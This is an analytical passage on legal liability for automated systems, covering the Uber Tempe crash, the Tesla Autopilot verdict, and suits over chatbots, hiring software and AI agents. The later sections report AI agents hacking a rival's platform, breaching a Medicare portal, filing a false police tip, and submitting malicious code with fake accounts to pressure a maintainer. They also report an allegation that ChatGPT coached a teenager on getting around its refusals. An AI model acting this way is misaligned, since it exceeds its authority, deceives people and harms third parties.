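Uber had no other company to share the loss with, so in theory it had a strong incentive to take precautions like these, but it didn't take them. It may have underestimated the risk, or expected to pay for only part of the harm an accident caused. Arizona didn't require a safety plan before testing started. One argument for requiring one is that liability can't make a company fix a danger it hasn't noticed.

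In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt (2019) raised the same problem with a Senate committee the day after the Board adopted its report. After an earlier crash, the NTSB had asked carmakers to build in limits so that drivers could use partial automation only in the conditions it was designed for. Five companies described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to its system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. Tesla's position leaves drivers to guard against their own complacency, which decades of research indicate they will do badly.

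### A quick settlement and a slow prosecution

Herzberg's family settled with Uber less than two weeks after the crash (12News, 2020), about a year and a half before the NTSB published its full findings. The family avoided a lawsuit in which Uber could have used Herzberg's conduct to argue for lower damages. But, as with the Therac-25, no court decided what a careful company would have done.

The Maricopa County Attorney would normally have handled the criminal case, but passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa's part in a public safety campaign with Uber created a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), announced in a one-page letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She may have thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, or only that a conviction would be too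 hard to obtain.

Polk was less certain about the operator. In her letter, she warned that the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert analyze what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County.

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez on one count of negligent homicide, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. She pleaded not guilty. The county attorney, Allister Adel, said in a statement quoted by Phoenix New Times that people who get behind the wheel "have a responsibility to control and operate that vehicle safely". Adel was treating Vasquez as an ordinary driver, although Uber had hired her to supervise an automated driving system. Her lawyer, Morrison, argued in *Defendant's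 Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the state had not presented its evidence to the grand jury fairly, and asked the court to order a new finding of probable cause.

The case never went to trial, so no jury weighed Vasquez's conduct against Uber's. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison. Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (ABC15).

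Uber faced commercial and regulatory consequences instead. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. But Arizona did not change its rules, so when the NTSB published its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more usefully, with 2018 guidance that asks companies testing above 25 mph to use either two operators or one with enhanced training. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance.

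### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for behaviour they had limited control over. Elish posted a first version of the paper in April 2016, before the Tempe crash, so the crash is a fair test of the idea.

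Elish's original evidence comes mainly from two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Because of misleading readings, the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the information the operators needed, and managers had left a recurring filter problem unsolved.

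In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people aboard died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors.

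These cases show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. Elish chose them as illustrations and studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Elish also gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample, because newspapers blamed the computer and not the technicians. Elish notes that the story became public only after months of inquiry, that the technicians had little way of knowing about the overdoses, and that the machine had not worked as designed. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed soon after a well-publicised accident, when they seemed able to intervene and the machine did what its designers intended.

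The Tempe crash fits this pattern well. Within days, the police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the operator. Coverage turned towards Vasquez after the video of her looking down became public. In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, the software did what Uber had designed it to do. Arizona also relied on the operator. Under an order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company had to declare in writing that its test cars met certain safety conditions only if it tested them with nobody inside. Because Vasquez was in the car, Uber did not have to make even that declaration.

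However, Vasquez had far more control than the operators in Elish's main examples. The Three Mile Island staff had misleading readings and the Air France pilots had confusing warnings, while she had a clear view of the road and working brakes. Blaming her also did not protect the technology's reputation very well, since the NTSB criticised Uber at length and Uber lost its test site. The 737 MAX crashes are a further problem for the theory. They were also highly publicised, the pilots had some chance to intervene and MCAS worked as designed, yet Boeing took most of the blame.

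The idea of a moral crumple zone combines the claims that the operator gets too much blame and the companies too little. The Tempe case supports the second claim much better than the first. A driver who watches television while supervising an experimental car deserves some punishment, and probation was not harsh. But the criminal process took five years to deal with her conduct, while prosecutors dismissed the question of Uber's criminal liability in one written sentence.

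Psychologists have since run experiments on how people divide blame when a human and a car share the driving, and Britain has passed a law giving users of approved self-driving cars immunity from prosecution for how the car drives. The Arizona prosecution gave safety drivers a strong reason to put their phones away, without giving their managers any new reason to check the camera recordings.

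## The Tesla Autopilot verdict: a jury puts percentages on fault

No court ever compared Rafaela Vasquez's fault with Uber's. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did divide fault between a driver and Tesla, after another crash in which the driver trusted a partly automated car and looked away. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, George McGee, and 33% to Tesla, which had developed the Autopilot driver-assistance system and built it into his car. The jury held Tesla liable for about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

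### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. On Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

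The two sides agreed on most of the facts. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers 1,000 feet in about 11 seconds.

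### The case against Tesla

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla under strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn. Quimbee lists three alleged design defects: drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't made for, drivers could easily get around its attention checks, and the system neither alerted McGee nor braked for the obstacles it detected.

According to the owner's manual, Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, although the NTSB had already asked carmakers to block this kind of use. Blocking it would have needed little new technology, because the car already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway when it capped the speed.

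The evidence on driver monitoring was even stronger. A driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings got a "strikeout", which turned the system off, but only until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict him. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the changes in a later Tesla recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because they would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

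The braking claim was weaker. The Tahoe was parked off the road, McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and about a minute earlier his car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. Alan Moore, another of the plaintiffs' experts, acknowledged that he had never said conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on.

The failure-to-warn claim depended on what drivers believed. In a partly staged commercial, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, later called the name "Autopilot" misleading. However, there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk's statements. The court also criticised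 the plaintiffs for taking some of Musk's remarks out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*.

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely and react to stop signs, but also that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Many people who supervise reliable machines probably hold both beliefs, so it is hard to say how much difference better warnings would have made.

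The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the crash data, some of which Tesla told them did not exist until an independent researcher recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake (Fortune, 2025), and Bloom found before the trial that it had not acted in bad faith. But in October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A developer usually holds the best record of what its system did, so if it can withhold that record with little penalty, victims will lose cases they should win.

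### Could the driver be the only cause?

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. It argued that his conduct was a superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that is so hard to foresee that the law treats it as the only cause and releases everyone who acted earlier. If so, Tesla would owe nothing, whereas comparative fault would only reduce what it owed by McGee's share.

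Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. Tesla had plenty of evidence against McGee too. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign without it. According to Law360, a psychologist testifying for Tesla told the jury that no improvement in the technology would have changed McGee's behaviour. Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019.

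Bloom had let the case go to trial because McGee's admission that he wasn't driving safely did not automatically make him solely responsible. She gave particular weight to his testimony that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

She was right to leave the question to a jury. Inattention is the most foreseeable way for a driver to misuse a system that does most of the driving, and Tesla had 23 records of this driver doing it. An operator nearly always acts last, so a broad version of the defence would make the moral crumple zone a rule of law. It would also free developers from liability for designs that encourage operators to look away. The defence makes more sense when the developer had no reason to expect the misuse, or when its design did nothing to encourage it.

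### What the percentages did to the compensation

On 1 August 2025 the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It gave Tesla a single share of the fault without dividing it among the alleged defects. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with both plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Nobody at the trial had to pay for the 67% that the jury assigned to him, so only the plaintiffs had a financial reason to argue that it was too high.

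Florida applies several liability, so Tesla owes 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. The other $86.43 million is McGee's share, of which the plaintiffs get only what he agreed to pay. Few drivers have close to that much money or insurance.

The same percentages would produce very different awards under other rules. The last two rows of the table cover a hypothetical case in which the driver himself suffered the $129 million of harm.

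| Who sues | Rule | Tesla pays in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders | Several liability, as in Florida | $42.57m |
| Bystanders | Joint and several liability | $129m |
| Bystanders | Joint and several only above 50%, as in Texas | $42.57m |
| The driver | Pure comparative fault | $42.57m |
| The driver | 50% bar | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, a court would usually subtract McGee's settlement payment from what Tesla owed. Tesla would have little hope of recovering the rest from him.

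The bottom row matters most for deterrence. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and that most states would give a driver who was 67% at fault nothing. In those states, a developer whose product makes its users careless can escape liability because of that carelessness. Tesla lost more than usual in *Benavides* partly because the car happened to hit two people who had done nothing wrong.

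### Punitive damages as a correction

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone and did not reduce them for McGee's share of the fault. The punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes.

Fortune reports that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. If the jury had awarded only compensation, Tesla would have paid $17.4 million less than the offer, excluding legal fees. The punitive damages raised the award against Tesla well above the offer.

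They also correct a weakness in dividing compensation by fault, which is that even a fair share can leave a company with too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose some drivers will be careless whatever the law does, and a stricter lockout would cost Tesla $50 million and prevent $100 million of harm to bystanders. Tesla should install it, but if the company pays only 33% of the harm, the lockout saves it only $33 million in compensation.

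Punitive damages of $86.43 million would have been enough to make Tesla bear all of the harm in *Benavides*, but the jury awarded more than twice that. Many victims of similar crashes don't recover in full, because they lack the evidence, settle cheaply, or are drivers with no claim. If they all did, the larger sum would look excessive. Tesla's total bill is about 1.9 times the harm, so the company would pay for all the harm on average if about 53% of similar crashes led to awards like this one. The actual share was almost certainly much lower in 2025, since Tesla had never before lost a trial over a fatal Autopilot crash.

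Florida doesn't award punitive damages to make up for a developer paying only its share, however. The jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In most cases the developer is merely careless, so it still pays only its share. The jury also had to consider Tesla's financial resources, which have little to do with how much harm a longer lockout would prevent.

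### The appeal: must a maker do more than its rivals?

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

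The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, set out the broadest objection in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. The Chamber argues that in 2019 carmakers did not normally restrict driver assistance to certain roads, watch drivers with cameras or brake for objects outside the lane, so buyers wouldn't have expected these features. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused more false alarms, which could lead to rear-end collisions. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance, so the verdict acts as an "innovation tax".

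The point about false alarms is a good reason to doubt the braking claim, but it doesn't apply to a stricter lockout, which would have affected only drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The statute the Chamber quotes also refers to "scientific and technical knowledge", which covers what engineers knew how to do as well as what other companies sold. American courts have long refused to treat common practice in an industry as the limit of its duties. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't either. If common practice were a complete defence, no carmaker would have to adopt a cheap precaution until its competitors did.

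The innovation argument is strongest for features that clearly save lives, such as automatic emergency braking, which a carmaker can sell without a system that steers on country roads. The plaintiffs' theory mainly creates liability for the steering system, and the two sides disagree about whether that system makes such roads safer.

The Chamber argues that drivers don't need a warning not to run a stop sign while groping for a phone. That is true, but it leaves out the less obvious risk that a car able to detect a parked vehicle would still drive into it. Bloom let the failure-to-warn claim proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Tesla replies that McGee never read the manual, in which case a clearer one wouldn't have helped.

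### How much punishment survives

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wants the court to remove the punitive damages entirely. It relies on *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. *Banner* is Tesla's best argument, because federal courts normally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law. The foundation also argues that a company shouldn't face punitive damages when somebody else bears most of the fault. Such a rule would prevent punitive damages from serving as a correction when the developer's share of fault is small, which is when that correction is needed most.

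The parties also disagree about the limit on any punitive damages. Florida caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the cap from the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla and the Chamber would calculate it from Tesla's share only. They cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with compensatory damages after the reduction for fault. They also argue that the U.S. Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than compensatory damages here.

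| Limit on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Total as a share of the $129m harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times all compensation (Bloom) | $200m | $242.57m | 188% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71m | $170.28m | 132% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $85.14m | 66% |
| None | $0 | $42.57m | 33% |

If the court reduced the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, Tesla would still pay more in total than the full compensatory damages. It would not under a one-to-one cap. More generally, a three-to-one cap lets a jury make a company pay for all the harm if the company is at least 25% at fault. A one-to-one cap requires at least 50%, which juries may rarely assign to a developer when a distracted driver was at the wheel.

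The Chamber has a fair complaint about Bloom's method. Under that method, a company only 1% responsible for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Chamber's own method is too lenient, because the same company could never pay more than $40,000 in total, even for gross negligence.

### Settlements since the verdict

Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 by a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it reached a confidential settlement, before a jury trial, over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge in that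 case had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*). The *Benavides* verdict gives lawyers on both sides a figure to bargain around, so settlements would probably shrink if the Eleventh Circuit reduced it.

In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed his no more than 20% of the way, which left Autopilot at least partly engaged, so Tesla has a better argument in Texas that the driver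 was the only cause. If a Texas jury assigned Tesla 50% of the fault or less, Tesla would owe only that share of the compensation.

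## Court cases over chatbots, hiring software and AI agents

Tesla built both the car and the software that steered it, so the Miami jury only had to compare one company with one driver. Chatbots, hiring tools and AI agents often involve a longer chain of companies. So far, courts have mostly been deciding which of these companies a victim can sue, and have hardly begun to divide damages among them.

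### An airline tries to disown its chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused the claim, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

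Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

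Air Canada also put some of the blame on the customer by pointing out that the linked page had the right answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its side badly. It relied on contract terms without submitting them, and it gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it isn't clear that the chatbot was AI. No supplier took part in the case. If another company built the chatbot, its contract with Air Canada would largely determine whether the airline could recover the damages from that company.

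The reasoning is still hard to dispute. The airline chose to use a chatbot, could test its answers and knew its own fares better than any supplier could. But such a small award is a weak deterrent. Few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so a deployer may find it cheaper to pay the occasional claim than to check its chatbot's answers.

### A hiring vendor as the employer's agent

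In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software, for discrimination. Unlike Moffatt, he sued only the supplier and none of the employers that used its product. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that every one of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50.

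The federal discrimination statutes cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that a software vendor was none of these. Mobley alleged that the software not only applied each employer's criteria mechanically but also recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is work that employers traditionally do themselves. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company that takes over this work can be liable as the employer's agent, whether it uses people or algorithms.

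Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and deletes everyone over 40, the employer has made the decision and the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the statutes didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Matthias described a responsibility gap caused by unpredictable machines, but this one comes from how a statute is read, so a court can close it by reading the statute differently.

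Lin dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it meant to discriminate. That left the disparate impact claim, which alleges that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose. A vendor can lose such a claim despite good intentions, so it has a reason to look for unintended bias.

| Date | Main ruling in *Mobley* |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday can be liable as the employers' agent |
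| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over may join the age claim as a group, for now |
| July 2025 | The group claim also covers features from HiredScore, a firm Workday bought in 2024 |
| May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias-testing data |
| June 2026 | Claims under California's discrimination law may proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday may not appeal before the case ends |

Workday's best argument against blame is that its customers choose how to use the software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company argued that customers can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" the software's features and that Workday doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Judge Lin pointed to a Workday tool that grades how well each applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low". She held that all the applicants share the question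 of whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gives to the grades. Workday can ask her to break up the group of applicants once both sides have exchanged evidence.

The settings will probably matter more at a trial. An employer that ignores everyone graded "low" has contributed to the result, but no employer is a defendant, just as George McGee was not a defendant at the Tesla trial. The plaintiffs may not need to sue an employer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin ruled in June 2026 that under California law Workday is liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

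If Workday loses, it may also struggle to recover money from its customers. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the main federal employment discrimination statute has no right to contribution from others who took part in the discrimination. A vendor that wants its customers to share the cost should therefore ask for an indemnity in the contract.

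Making the vendor liable is good for deterrence because each employer sees only its own applicants, while the vendor can compare results across customers and correct a fault for all of them. Chang reports in *Algorithm as Agent* that about 1.1 billion applications passed through Workday's software in the period the age claim covers. Lin also wrote that employers can't avoid liability by handing hiring to somebody else. Colorado's legislature has tried to define in advance the respective duties of developers and deployers of such tools.

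One objection to Lin's theory is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, but employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang replies that employers keep enough control because they can reconfigure the software, override it or cancel the contract. That seems right, but it is awkward for employers, because they could have used the same control to prevent discrimination.

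The ruling on bias tests could matter as much as the agency theory. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge let Workday keep its test data from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results. Vendors might avoid testing if the results could be used against them, but this protection could also let a vendor find bias, keep selling the tool and leave applicants to prove the bias without the vendor's test data.

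No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In July 2026, while the parties were still exchanging evidence, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early over whether the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by job applicants. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she found that an appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end.

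### Google's part in the Character.AI app

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether liability could reach beyond a company that sold its own product, as Workday did, to one a step further back in the supply chain. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play fictional characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became dependent on a character from *Game of Thrones* and withdrew from family and school life. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the character had urged him to "come home" to it. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

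*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Google's alleged role. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as Google engineers. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two engineers left and started Character Technologies, which from 2023 ran its model on Google's cloud computers. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the model and brought both founders back. Garcia alleged that the deal left Character Technologies a shell, in which case a verdict against it alone might have been worth little.

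Judge Anne Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into the product and doing so created a defect that caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the model, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Publishing research that a startup then copies would not count as supplying a component.

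The second theory is aiding and abetting, which requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known, and that it substantially helped with it. On knowledge, Conway relied on internal Google research warning that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court found that a platform open to everyone had not aided the terrorists who used it. Conway distinguished Google's help from that case because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to one customer.

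The two theories give developers different incentives. The knowledge requirement can penalise a company for studying its own models, because research that finds a danger becomes evidence that the company knew about it. A developer that never looked would be safer from that claim. Product liability for a defective component applies whether or not the developer knew of the defect, so the developer benefits from research that leads to a fix. It is the better theory for encouraging safety work, provided courts don't apply it to suppliers of general-purpose computing, who can't inspect every customer's product.

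Google denied the central facts. A spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it". Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and evidence might have changed the result. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, she could not consider anything Google or Character Technologies had done since 2021 to fix the problems the research identified.

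The companies had also argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, which could have defeated the claims against all the defendants. Conway did not accept that argument at that early stage. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. No jury therefore considered whether Google had supplied a defective component, or how to divide fault between Google and the app's maker.

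### Misuse as a defence

OpenAI has argued that the fault lies with the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They said OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but had not ended the conversations.

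In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed "misuse" and "unauthorized" use of ChatGPT, among other things. The company's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The parents alleged that ChatGPT itself had suggested ways to phrase requests to avoid a refusal.

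An answer only states a defendant's position, and no court had ruled on this one by the end of 2025. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee. This is a demanding test, much like the one for the superseding cause that Tesla argued. Less surprising misuse can still reduce the damages as comparative fault.

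The 377 flags would make it hard to call Adam's use unforeseeable, as McGee's 23 strikeouts did in Tesla's case. The repeated referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI, because they suggest it took some care. A court would still have to decide whether more referrals were an adequate response to a user who kept returning to the subject. The terms of use add little to OpenAI's defense, because forbidding a dangerous use shows that a company expected somebody to try it.

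Courts also have an economic reason to be cautious about reducing damages in a case like this. Comparative fault normally encourages victims to look after themselves, but a teenager in a suicidal crisis is very unlikely to respond to the prospect of his parents receiving less money. A reduction would therefore do little except weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harm. The case for the defence is much stronger when a competent adult deliberately bypasses a safeguard to harm someone else, because liability can deter that person.

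### Developers whose own agents broke into other systems

When a developer runs the system itself, there is no user to blame. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent hacked a rival's platform on its own. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government didn't learn of the breach until September.

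During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Uber also ran its own system in Tempe, but there prosecutors could charge the operator in the driver's seat. In the 2026 incidents, no customer had chosen the task, and the website owners had not agreed to take part. A developer could at most argue that a victim's security was poor or that one of the developer's employees had set up the test carelessly. The second argument wouldn't help the developer much, because employers are normally liable for their employees' carelessness.

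In theory this is the best arrangement for safety because the company bears the whole loss, but it works only if the loss comes to light and somebody puts a monetary value on it. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a claim for damages might not be worth much, even if the security failure was serious. The developer also holds the logs, and in both cases months passed before the authorities heard what had happened.

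Criminal hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and there may be no such person when an AI agent breaks in on its own. Negligence is easier to show, and each incident makes it easier by making the next one more foreseeable. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, so it could hardly call another one unforeseeable.

The authorities responded mainly with criticism and plans for stricter rules. Australia began planning tougher regulation of AI, and its prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable". The Philadelphia police said the same of the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip. Public embarrassment, rather than a damages award, led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations, an easy precaution it could have taken earlier.

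Blame is harder to assign when one organisation builds an agent and another runs it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm resulted. Anthropic had trained a model that would do this, and the institute had chosen the conditions that allowed it. Either could have prevented the attack, so holding only one of them responsible would make little sense.

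### When a customer's agent exceeds its instructions

Most AI agents will work for customers who set a goal and let the agent choose the method. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it. The developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The agents can't be defendants, so the copyright owner may have nobody to sue.

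The example is hypothetical and relies partly on copyright law, under which direct infringement requires someone's voluntary act of copying. In other areas of law, the customer is less likely to escape liability. Reed and colleagues note that a United Nations model law on automated contracts makes the user responsible for deals the system makes, unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was doing something its user didn't intend. The outcome in *Moffatt* was similar. Air Canada had presumably never wanted its chatbot to offer refunds after travel, but it still had to honour the answer.

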